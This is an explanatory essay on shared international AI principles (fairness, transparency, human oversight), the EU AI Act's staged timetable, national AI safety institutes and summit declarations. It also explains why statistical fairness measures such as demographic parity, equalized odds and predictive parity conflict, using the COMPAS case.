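# Shared international AI principles (fairness, transparency, human oversight) and national AI safety institutions

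## Where the shared principles and the safety institutions come from

International artificial intelligence (AI) principles are general statements by governments about how people should build and use AI. Since 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the G20, UNESCO, the G7 and the Council of Europe have all issued or endorsed them. Three principles recur in these statements, namely fairness, transparency (the people AI affects should be able to learn when and how it is used) and human oversight (people should keep control of AI). National AI safety institutions are state-backed technical bodies that test advanced AI. The first two, in Britain and the United States, date from November 2023.

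A principle such as "AI should be fair" is too general to show an engineer or an official what to do. Its legal weight depends on the kind of text that contains it. Most international AI principles are soft law, which governments or companies endorse without any legal duty to follow it. Binding law, which consists of statutes, regulations and ratified treaties, creates duties that a court or an authority can enforce.

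An AI model is a trained program, and an AI system is the product that someone builds around a model and puts to use. For example, a recruitment tool that ranks job applicants is a system, and the large language model it runs on is a model. Thousands of systems can use the same model, and whether a recruitment tool treats applicants fairly depends on its data, its settings and the people who use it as well as on its model. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Deployment means making a model available to users outside the company that built it. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as a series of increasingly difficult hacking tasks.

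### The voluntary texts

The oldest intergovernmental text is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society did the preparatory work in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019, and ministers adopted the text in May 2019. The 36 countries that were then members signed, as did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD has since counted 47 adherents. An OECD Recommendation is a political commitment that adherents are expected to do their best to meet, but it is not legally binding.

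The Recommendation contains five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI and five recommendations for governments. It does not give the three ideas equal standing. Transparency has its own heading. Fairness is listed without a definition among many other values, between diversity and social justice. Human oversight appears as an example of the safeguards that developers and users should adopt ("such as capacity for human agency and oversight"), in a way that suits the context and the state of the art. A separate clause, under safety, covers ways to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

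Ministers of the G20 (2019) took up the OECD principles within weeks, at a meeting in Tsukuba, Japan. This brought in China and Russia, which belong to the G20 but had not signed the OECD text (The Japan Times, 2019). The ministers attached the principles as an annex and labelled them non-binding. The G20 "supports" the five principles, which concern whoever develops or operates AI, but only "takes note of" the five recommendations, which concern governments.

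The G20 annex keeps the 2019 wording, but the OECD revised its own text in 2023 and 2024. Governments that endorsed the G20 version have therefore endorsed slightly different principles on human oversight and transparency from those that follow the current OECD text. The G20 version refers to "capacity for human determination", which the OECD has replaced with human agency and oversight. Under the 2019 transparency wording, a person harmed by an AI decision is entitled to challenge it on the basis of "plain and easy-to-understand information" about the factors and logic behind it. The current OECD text calls for plain information to help people understand an output, but only "where feasible and useful". It lists information for challenging an output separately and does not require it to be plain. The revision also added other information to the transparency principle, including the sources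 of a system's data and the system's capabilities and limitations.

According to UNESCO, the United Nations organisation for education, science and culture, all 193 of its member states adopted its text on AI ethics in November 2021. The text, published as *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is soft law, which states apply "on a voluntary basis". The United States was not a member at the time. It attended that year's drafting talks as one of 49 observers, alongside representatives of 102 member states, according to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021).

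UNESCO's ten principles include one on fairness and non-discrimination, one on transparency and explainability, and one on human oversight and determination. UNESCO's text goes further than the OECD's on human oversight. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, states should ensure that ethical and legal liability can always be traced to a human being, and as a rule nobody should cede life-and-death decisions to an AI system. UNESCO's wide membership made it harder to agree on a definition of AI, and its text expressly declines to give a single one, instead describing systems that process data in a way that "resembles intelligent behaviour". The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The OECD reports that the European Union (EU), the Council of Europe, the United States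 and the United Nations all use this definition in laws or guidance, so there is more agreement on what an AI system is than on what would make one fair.

In October 2023 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, published eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct under the name of the Hiroshima Process. These were meant for a narrower audience than the earlier texts, namely organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The preamble includes fairness among the values that developers should respect. For transparency, developers should publish reports on a system's capabilities, its limitations and the uses for which it is and is not suitable. None of the eleven principles is about human oversight. The first principle is to find and reduce risks before and after release, using methods that include independent external testing. The earlier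 texts dealt mainly with how AI affects people in use, while the Hiroshima principles also cover what a developer should find out about a model before anyone uses it.

### The treaty

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, turned the principles into a treaty. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU were among the first ten to sign (Eunews, 2024). Article 8 requires parties to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and the risk, but does not specify that the oversight be human. Article 10 covers equality and the prohibition of discrimination, as existing international and domestic law define them. This gives fairness a firmer legal basis than a list of values does, but does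 not create a new way to measure it.

Albania became the convention's 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), and the signatories include every member of the G7. Signing expresses an intention that becomes a duty only on ratification. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, and no other signatory had done so by July. Under the Council of Europe's published conditions, the convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from the organisation's member states, and then a wait of more than three months before it enters into force. The EU is not a member state, so in July the convention still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

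Each party that ratifies the convention would also have a large choice to make about private companies. It must address the risks they create, but it may either apply the convention's own duties to them or take "other appropriate measures". Ukraine has declared that it will take other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Because private companies develop nearly all frontier models, two states could both be bound by the treaty and still have quite different obligations for the models that matter most.

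### The EU AI Act and its timetable

Much the most detailed binding text is the EU AI Act, a regulation that entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It governs systems by the risk of their use and general-purpose models by their capabilities. For systems, the European Commission's *AI Act* overview distinguishes four tiers:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans nine practices outright, among them social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and untargeted scraping of facial images.
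- **High risk.** This tier covers systems that can seriously affect health, safety or basic rights. Some are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as AI for robot-assisted surgery. Others appear on a list of sensitive uses: sorting CVs, scoring exams, deciding who obtains a loan.
- **Limited risk.** The duty is mainly one of disclosure, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine or marking synthetic images as synthetic.
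- **Minimal or no risk.** The Act adds no duties specific to this tier.

The three principles become engineering requirements mainly in the high-risk tier. Providers must look for bias in their data and correct it, give the organisations that use the system enough information to use it properly, and design it so that a person can oversee it while it runs. These requirements do not yet apply, because in July 2026 the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", published in the Official Journal nine days before the first of them would have taken effect. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except the last, which comes from the amending regulation.

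| Date | What begins to apply | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the first eight practices | In force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models | In force |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure duties; enforcement of the bans and of the duties on general-purpose models | In force |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for marking synthetic content | In force for four days |
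| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit | Postponed from August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | Postponed from August 2027 |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities already use | Pending |

The amended Act already permits a company that sells CV-sorting software in the EU to process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to detect bias, but the duty to look for bias begins only in December 2027. A high-risk system that is on the market before that date will come under the rules only if its design later changes significantly or if it is intended for use by public authorities. General EU law on discrimination and data protection already applies to the company. Of the three principles, only transparency has seen any of the Act's main duties begin.

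The delay arose because legislators had agreed on the rule well before anyone had settled how to check it. Companies were supposed to be able to show compliance by following harmonised standards, technical documents that translate a legal requirement into steps and measurements. A company that follows them is legally presumed to comply. The two European standards bodies in charge missed their deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. One standard, on quality management, came out that month, but the rest were still in development. National authorities were also late.

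The EU is further along with general-purpose models. Providers of the most advanced ones must notify the Commission when they are developing one, and must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms such as help with building weapons. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists the powers that the Commission's AI Office has had since 2 August 2026. The office can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require measures against a risk, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It prefers to start with technical talks and use these powers if talks fail. The strongest testing power in force under the Act covers dangerous models, while the duties closest to fairness and human oversight, which cover systems in everyday use, are still a year or more away.

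### From principles to testing

Governments had reached the same priority by another route in 2023. The principles of 2019 and 2021 suited AI with a known purpose, such as credit scoring or medical diagnosis, where an official could at least ask who might be harmed and how. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the much stronger GPT-4 four months later, and neither had a single purpose. Developers often learned what such models could do only after training them, and sometimes only after releasing them. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ministers trying to judge this claim had little evidence beyond the companies' own tests, and few civil servants who could have repeated those tests.

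Britain acted first, setting up a taskforce in the spring of 2023 with £100 million of initial funding. It hired researchers from the AI industry and universities, and invited other governments to a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration there on the risks of frontier AI. Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, and the United States announced its own institute, since renamed, within the Department of Commerce. The immediate purpose was to give each government its own knowledge of what the most powerful models could do. Neither government tasked its institute with applying the OECD or UNESCO principles.

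Checking whether an AI system follows a principle takes the skill to measure it, access to the system, and enough independence to report a bad result. The standards bodies have not yet supplied the measurements for most of the EU's high-risk rules, and the voluntary texts leave checking largely to the governments and companies that endorse them. The new institutions have skilled staff and some access to the most advanced models. But a frontier model that fails to help with a cyberattack may still power a hiring tool that rejects qualified women, and a test for the first problem does not detect the second. Do the institutions check what governments agreed on in 2019 and 2021, or did governments build them to check something else?

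## How far international agreement on AI principles goes

Governments can agree about AI at four levels. They can use the same word, such as "fairness". They can define the word the same way. They can adopt the same rule, so that a company has the same duty in each country. And they can check compliance the same way, so that a system that passes in one country would pass in another. Agreement on AI principles is nearly complete on wording but declines quickly over the next three levels.

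Privacy is an example of agreement moving through the levels. In 2018, a Chinese white paper on AI standards and an Indian discussion paper on AI strategy both addressed it. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Chinese paper accepted that AI could gather more information about people than they had consented to share, while the Indian paper called for the public to understand enough to consent effectively. At that point, the two countries used the same term but agreed on little else about privacy. China then passed a data protection statute in 2021 and India passed one in 2023. Under both laws, consent is one of the main grounds on which a company may use personal data. Brazil had adopted a law similar to the EU's in 2018.

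These governments had a commercial reason to match the EU. Companies can send personal data freely from the EU to another country once the European Commission finds that the country protects data to an equivalent standard, and the Commission examines the country's regulator as well as its statute. Even so, countries still differ most in how they check compliance. The EU requires every member state to have an independent data protection authority, whereas China's lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration, which also censors the internet. The process was also slow, with China's statute coming four decades after OECD members adopted privacy guidelines in 1980.

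AI principles have no close equivalent of this incentive. The EU AI Act covers foreign companies whose systems have effects in the EU, which may lead some of them to follow it everywhere, but a foreign government gains little by copying it.

### What researchers have counted

Most studies of agreement on AI principles count how many documents include each principle. The best-known is *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), which covers 84 sets of guidelines from governments, companies, universities, professional bodies and campaign groups. No principle appeared in all of them, but transparency appeared in 73, fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

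Fjeld and colleagues (2020) examined 36 documents and grouped what they found into eight principles. Corrêa and colleagues identified 17 principles in 200 documents from 37 countries, written in five languages. The table compares the results for the three principles that recur in the intergovernmental texts. The figures for Fjeld and colleagues are taken from Corrêa and colleagues' paper.

| Count | Documents | Transparency | Fairness | Closest category to human oversight |
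|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 87% | 81% | Freedom and autonomy, 40% |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 94% | 100% | Human control of technology, 69% |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | Among the top five | Among the top five | No separate category |

Human oversight has less support than fairness and transparency, though how much less depends on how researchers group the principles. Corrêa and colleagues put the autonomy of human decisions in the same group as democratic values and "technological sovereignty" (a country's self-sufficiency in technology). Their count for that group can therefore include both a government that wants a doctor to approve every AI diagnosis and one that wants its own AI industry.

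*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026), the newest count, covers 74 national AI strategies, including successive versions from the same country. Ethical use of AI appears in 68 and support for national research in 71, but only 23 have human rights as a goal. Fewer than 35 include respect for human dignity or a commitment to diversity and inclusion, and fewer than 30 focus on legislation and regulation. Faveri and Bhasin call this pattern "divergence-within-convergence", meaning that governments adopt similar general language but differ on what to do about it.

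These figures probably overstate the gap somewhat. A national strategy is mainly a plan for investment and skills, and a government may pass laws that its strategy doesn't mention. The AI Act, for example, binds every EU member state whatever its national strategy contains. Still, the strategies show how easily a government can include ethics in a strategy without any measures to put it into effect.

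### What counting words can show

Counting the documents that mention a principle can show that a vocabulary has spread, but it is much weaker evidence of a shared definition. Researchers have to decide which words belong to which principle, and if they define a category broadly, they will find agreement almost anywhere. Jobin and colleagues used a fairness category that includes non-discrimination, diversity, access to AI, consistency and the right to challenge a decision. When they read the documents more closely, they found large differences within that category. Companies wrote about fairness and unwanted bias but mentioned discrimination much less often. Public bodies particularly emphasised the labour market, and data protection offices preferred audits for achieving fairness.

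Corrêa and colleagues give an example of two different definitions of fairness. New Zealand's AI Forum, an industry body, defines it as AI systems not causing unjust harm. The Internet Society, a non-profit, connects it with AI providing social and economic opportunities for everyone. A bank that refuses to use AI would meet the first definition without providing any of the opportunities described in the second.

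Counting also treats documents as independent, and many are not. The 84 documents include three annual reports from one research institute and two versions of the same engineering guidelines. The problem is greater among intergovernmental texts because there are so few of them. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) collects 13 documents that international bodies published between 2018 and 2025. Eight come from the EU, four of those from a single expert group, and the collection contains both the OECD principles and the G20's copy of them. When several of these documents share wording, it may be because the same people wrote it or because one body copied another.

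Most of the AI principles documents in these collections come from rich countries. The United States and Britain produced 34 of the 84 documents in one collection, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own. Corrêa and colleagues' collection is more than twice as large but similarly skewed, with 58 documents from the United States, 24 from Britain and 20 from Germany, compared with 11 from China, one from India and one from Africa. They suggest that this was partly because of the languages they worked in (English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish) and their unfamiliarity with where to look. Lack of interest in AI cannot explain China's low count, since its researchers published more papers on the subject than American ones in 2019. Almost two thirds of Corrêa and colleagues' collection dates from 2017 to 2019, before ChatGPT.

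Faveri and Bhasin searched more widely, looking for a strategy in every country. They found 95 countries that had one, although they left out 11 strategies that were not in English. Their results for Africa suggest that texts can also match because governments borrow them. African countries' strategies follow the African Union's more closely than EU members' strategies follow the EU's, and Faveri and Bhasin suggest that African governments with few AI specialists may have used the regional text as a template. Matching texts are then weak evidence that several governments considered the question and reached the same answer, although borrowing can be a sensible way to write a policy and a government may fully support what it borrows.

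### Whether principles can change practice

Suppose that the counts are right and nearly everyone endorses the same principles. The best-known argument that this would not be enough comes from the Oxford researcher Brent Mittelstadt. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, starts from the resemblance between AI principles and those of medical ethics, which ask doctors to respect patients' autonomy, do good, avoid harm and act justly. Those principles have influenced medical practice. Mittelstadt attributes this to four conditions that AI development lacks:

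1. Doctors share an aim, which is the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty to patients, meaning a duty to put their interests first. AI developers have nobody in the patient's position. A company that builds a hiring tool owes its main duty to its shareholders, and what suits them may not suit the job applicants.
2. Medicine has a long history that gives content to the idea of a good doctor. The profession revised its standards as new treatments and scandals exposed their faults, as after the Nazi experiments on prisoners. AI developers come from many fields with different norms, and may never meet or hear of the people their work harms.
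3. Medicine has tested ways of turning principles into decisions, such as ethics committees, licensing boards and detailed codes. In AI such methods exist mostly in universities. Each step from a principle to a technical requirement also involves a new choice of values, so the consensus on the principle does not justify the requirement.
4. Doctors who behave badly can lose their licence or face a lawsuit. A software engineer who breaks a professional association's code can be expelled from the association and carry on working. Mittelstadt cites a review of research on such codes, which found no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless an organisation made the code part of its culture and enforced it.

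Mittelstadt concludes that consensus on principles can hide deep disagreement. "Fairness" and "dignity" are what philosophers call essentially contested concepts, which people can reasonably and sincerely understand in conflicting ways. Two governments that endorse fairness discover the conflict only when someone has to write a requirement. Until then, developers decide what the word means, and a company can gain a reputation for ethics by endorsing a principle without changing its practices.

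Vague agreement can still be a first step towards law. Lawmakers can draw a list of problems and a vocabulary from principles, and critics can hold a government to them. Mittelstadt largely accepts this, writing that the approach "could be deemed successful" if a regulatory framework with clear duties towards users were to emerge from AI ethics. An EU expert group published ethics guidelines in 2019, and the Commission proposed the AI Act two years later. Golpayegani and colleagues describe the Act as a response to the limited practical effect of non-binding texts. The history of medicine also lends this view some support. In the United States, law and principle developed together, with the National Research Act of 1974 and the Belmont Report of 1978 both following abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated.

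Seven years on, Mittelstadt's fourth premise, that AI development lacks strong legal accountability, has weakened most, at least in the EU, where the Commission can now fine providers of general-purpose models. His third, that AI development lacks proven methods for putting principles into practice, has held up well. Corrêa and colleagues found practical tools for applying principles in only 2% of the documents they reviewed, and the EU had to postpone its duties for high-risk AI systems partly because the technical standards were not ready. The first premise also holds, since the AI Act regulates AI much as the EU regulates product safety and does not oblige developers to put users' interests before their own.

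The EU's example is limited as evidence. The EU already had a legislature whose rules bind 27 countries and the companies that sell there. The OECD and UNESCO have no such power, so each of their members would have to pass its own law. It is also hard to know whether the principles led to the Act or the EU would have regulated AI anyway, as it regulates most products. I think the principles influenced what the Act covers, but they don't explain why the EU could enact it.

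### Who signed the summit declarations

Four international AI summits since 2023 have ended with declarations. These are another test of how far governments agree, because each government had to decide whether to endorse a specific text.

| Summit | Who signed | Position of the US, UK and China | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | All three signed | Risks from frontier models |
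| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders' declaration: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers' statement: 27 countries and the EU | US and UK signed both, China neither | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | China signed, US and UK did not | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 countries and two organisations | All three signed | Access to AI and its benefits |

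Press reports differ on how many countries signed the New Delhi Declaration. ThePrint (2026) reported 88, but its list includes the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counts 86 countries and two international organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, bringing the total to 91 signatories, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

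The Bletchley declaration lists fairness, transparency and appropriate human oversight in one sentence, among other matters that governments need to address. Most of the rest concerns the dangers of the most capable models. China signed the declaration. Six months later, it took part in the ministers' meeting in Seoul but did not sign the statement there. The Seoul statement went further than Bletchley towards a common rule because it included a plan to identify thresholds at which the risks from a frontier model would become severe.

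The British government said it refused to sign in Paris because the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The US vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. Neither government objected to fairness, transparency or human oversight as such. Five months earlier, both had signed the Council of Europe's treaty, which has firmer provisions on transparency and discrimination, although the United States had changed president in between. The refusals suggest a dispute over who should govern AI, and how strictly, more than one over the three principles.

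The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration on AI without becoming more favourable to international rules. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. It could endorse the declaration five months later without changing anything it did, because the declaration contained no concrete commitments. The official text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, promises respect for national sovereignty and "takes note" of a charter on spreading access to AI, which it describes as voluntary and non-binding.

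The number of signatories tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, but they did not all endorse the same thing. Britain invited a small group of countries in 2023, while more than 100 sent representatives to New Delhi. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also describes a decisive shift in subject, from hazards to spreading the benefits of AI. A count of signatures across the four summits therefore combines support for managing the risks of frontier models with support for wider access to them.

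### China's principles and the OECD's

China is the hardest case for the claim that agreement is global, because its political system differs most from those of the countries that wrote the OECD text. Three Chinese statements of AI principles appeared in 2019. A research institute issued the *Beijing AI Principles* and an industry alliance issued a pledge of self-discipline, both with official endorsement. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, a study of Chinese academic writing, describes the third, the *Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI*, as the government's own initiative.

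Much of the wording matches. The *Governance Principles* include fairness and justice, and call on developers to eliminate bias and discrimination in data and algorithm design. Under the heading of safety and controllability, they also call for systems to become more transparent and explainable. Ethical norms that the same government committee issued in 2021 add that people should be able to stop dealing with an AI system, or halt its operation, at any time. As written, this is a stronger statement of human oversight than the OECD's, which mentions oversight as one example of a safeguard.

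The OECD's and China's AI principles differ more in purpose than in wording. The OECD connects its principles with individual rights, the rule of law and democratic values. The Chinese text begins with harmony and the common well-being of humanity, and its term "controllability" could mean control by the state as well as by the user. The difference is clearer in binding law. One article of China's 2023 rules on generative AI requires providers to prevent discrimination, improve transparency and uphold "core socialist values". Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. China had some of its AI rules and checks before the EU did, but they serve political aims that the OECD's members do not share.

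China has nevertheless endorsed the OECD's language. In 2019, it joined the rest of the G20 in accepting principles that call on those who develop and operate AI to respect human rights and democratic values. Chinese officials describe their own system as a form of democracy, so they could accept the phrase "democratic values" without agreeing that democracy requires competitive elections.

Chinese interest in AI ethics is not meant only for foreign audiences. In the study of Chinese academic writing, 110 works referred to ethical guidelines. More than half of these cited European guidelines, and about a quarter cited guidelines from the Chinese government. Scholars do not make policy, but their citations suggest that people in China who work on discrimination or privacy recognise many of the problems that Europeans describe.

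### Real agreement or convenient vagueness

There is a good case that governments agree on something substantial. In the collection of 200 documents, the five most common principles are the same in North America and Europe, and Asia's differ by only one. On privacy, countries with very different political systems have gone beyond endorsing the same principle and passed similar laws. It also seems unlikely that so many governments, companies and campaign groups would have named discrimination and secrecy as problems if all they shared was a wish to look respectable.

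Countries may have agreed on AI principles because the principles are vague, since agreement tends to stop where the texts become more specific or demanding. Fairness has the widest support in texts that leave it undefined. The EU, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan all signed a Council of Europe treaty that lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. The United States did not join the Paris declaration but later joined one that committed it to nothing. Endorsing fairness, transparency and human oversight also reveals little about a government's policy, because no government would publicly endorse unfair, secret AI outside human control.

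Both accounts can be true of the same text because they concern different levels of agreement. Governments broadly agree on which kinds of harm count as a problem, which is useful because a regulator in Brazil and one in Japan can at least discuss the same complaint. The evidence for agreement on remedies is much weaker. Nearly all governments would object to a hiring tool that rejected women for being women, but they have not agreed on how large a difference in rejection rates would show discrimination, whether the employer must look for one, or who should check.

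## Fairness: one word, several incompatible measures

A company that sorts job applications with software could mean four things by calling the software fair. The software might apply the same criteria to everyone (equal treatment), select men and women at the same rate (equal outcomes), make mistakes about them equally often (equal error rates), or give scores that predict performance equally well for both (equal reliability). Governments that endorse fairness rarely specify which they mean. The choice matters because, outside a few special cases, neither software nor a human recruiter can achieve the last three together.

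### The four measures

Equal treatment usually means that the software ignores a person's sex or race. A developer can delete those columns from the data, but large gaps in outcomes may remain because other data also differ between groups. For example, a tool that marks down career breaks will probably reject more mothers than fathers without knowing anyone's sex. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) assumes a tool that cannot see a person's group, and points out that it can still be biased between groups.

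The other measures use probabilities to compare results across groups. Let G be a person's group, either a or b. Let Y be 1 if the person has the quality the tool is meant to predict, such as being able to do the job, and 0 if not. Let D be 1 if the tool predicts that quality and 0 if it doesn't. P(D=1 | G=a) is the probability that the tool makes a positive prediction about someone in group a.

- **Demographic parity** (equal outcomes): P(D=1 | G=a) = P(D=1 | G=b). The tool selects the same share of each group, however many people in it are qualified.
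- **Equalized odds** (equal error rates): P(D=1 | Y=y, G=a) = P(D=1 | Y=y, G=b), for both y=0 and y=1. Qualified people have the same chance of selection in either group, and so do unqualified people.
- **Predictive parity** (equal reliability): P(Y=1 | D=1, G=a) = P(Y=1 | D=1, G=b). Of the people the tool selects, the same share is really qualified in each group.

Many tools produce a score instead of a yes or no. Calibration measures the reliability of these scores. For example, in each group, about 70% of the people with a score of 70% should have the quality the tool predicts. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity once someone sets a cut-off, because one group may have many people far above the cut-off while the other has many just above it.

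### Why the measures conflict

The conflict became widely known through a dispute about COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica, an American news organisation, found in 2016 that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, re-examined ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and confirmed both findings. Because COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, it could not also satisfy equalized odds.

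The reason is arithmetic. In a group of N people, the base rate p is the share who will reoffend. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags as high-risk, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. The positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.

1. The group contains pN reoffenders, so the tool correctly flags pN × TPR people.
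2. For every correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. With a precision of 0.8, for example, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones. The tool therefore wrongly flags pN × TPR × (1−PPV)/PPV people.
3. The group contains (1−p)N people who will not reoffend. Dividing the wrong flags by this number gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out:

FPR = (p/(1−p)) × ((1−PPV)/PPV) × TPR

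If two groups have the same precision (PPV) and true positive rate (TPR), only the first factor can differ between them, and it depends entirely on the base rate. The table shows two groups of 1,000 people, each with a PPV and TPR of 0.8.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 (p = 0.5) | 200 (p = 0.2) |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 400 | 160 |
| Non-reoffenders the tool flags | 100 | 40 |
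| Precision | 400 of 500, or 80% | 160 of 200, or 80% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500, or 20% | 40 of 800, or 5% |

A harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get a high-risk rating as a harmless person in group B, although the tool is equally precise in both groups and finds the same share of reoffenders. Equalizing the false positive rates would make at least one of those other two measures unequal. Cutting group A's false positive rate to 5% while keeping its precision at 80% would mean flagging only 100 of its 500 reoffenders. Raising group B's false positive rate to 20% would mean flagging 120 more harmless people, and half of the group's flags would then be wrong. The tool also fails demographic parity, because it flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

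In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had the same precision and true positive rate for both groups, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual gap was wider, partly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of reoffenders among black defendants than among white defendants.

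Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They set three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score (y) in both groups for people who have the quality, and the same average score (x) in both groups for people who lack it. Calibration implies that a group's average score equals its base rate, p, so (1−p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x/(1−y) = p/(1−p). Since x and y are the same for both groups, p must be too. The one exception is perfect prediction, where y is 1 and x is 0, so the division is impossible and the base rates can differ.

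A legislature can choose a measure, or decide how large a gap it will accept on each, but it cannot remove the conflict through better drafting. Banning algorithms would not remove it either, because the theorem applies equally to scores that people assign. Allowing small deviations helps little, because Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a tool can come close to all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

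### Which measure matters

The case for equal reliability is that a score should mean what it appears to mean. If a 70% risk score meant a real risk of 80% in one group and 60% in the other, a judge who knew this would have a reason to take race into account. For this reason, designers of educational and psychological tests have long used calibration as a standard of fairness. Flores and colleagues, who also criticised ProPublica's analysis, argued that calibration was the right test for COMPAS.

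The case for equal error rates is that a defendant who would not have reoffended has done nothing to deserve a high-risk rating, even if the ratings are reliable on average. Chouldechova connects this objection to sentencing. Suppose a court sentences everyone rated low-risk to one year in prison and everyone rated high-risk to three. Among defendants who would not have reoffended, the expected difference in sentence between the two groups is the difference between the two sentences times the difference between the groups' false positive rates. In the example above, this is two years times 15 percentage points, so these defendants would be sentenced to about three and a half months more in group A than in group B, on average.

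The same gap would have a different effect if a high-risk rating led to help. American federal courts use another instrument, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, to help reduce reoffending, and people it rates as high-risk may benefit. Chouldechova concludes that fairness is a social and ethical concept and that no statistical property of a tool can guarantee it.

Demographic parity suits some decisions better than others. Chouldechova considers it appropriate for hiring or university admissions, where a law may require similar proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime. In medicine it could be absurd, since a breast cancer test that flagged as many men as women would be useless. One advantage of demographic parity is that it can be measured without knowing who is truly qualified or dangerous. People debating COMPAS treat reoffending as a known fact, but courts mostly observe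 arrests, and if police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the measured base rates will exaggerate any real difference. Employers have a similar problem when they train a tool on past managers' ratings, because the tool can be perfectly calibrated even if the ratings it predicts are biased.

These are arguments against a single measure of fairness for every use of AI. Each particular use still needs a specified measure, because otherwise the developer chooses it and may pick the one on which its product does best.

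### What the EU and Colorado require

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to use relevant and sufficiently representative data. They must also examine the data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The article names none of the fairness measures above and sets no maximum gap. The reference to discrimination law makes the duty somewhat more specific, because that law covers indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. But courts decide such cases on their facts, without a fixed statistical test. The technical standards, which are late, could supply one.

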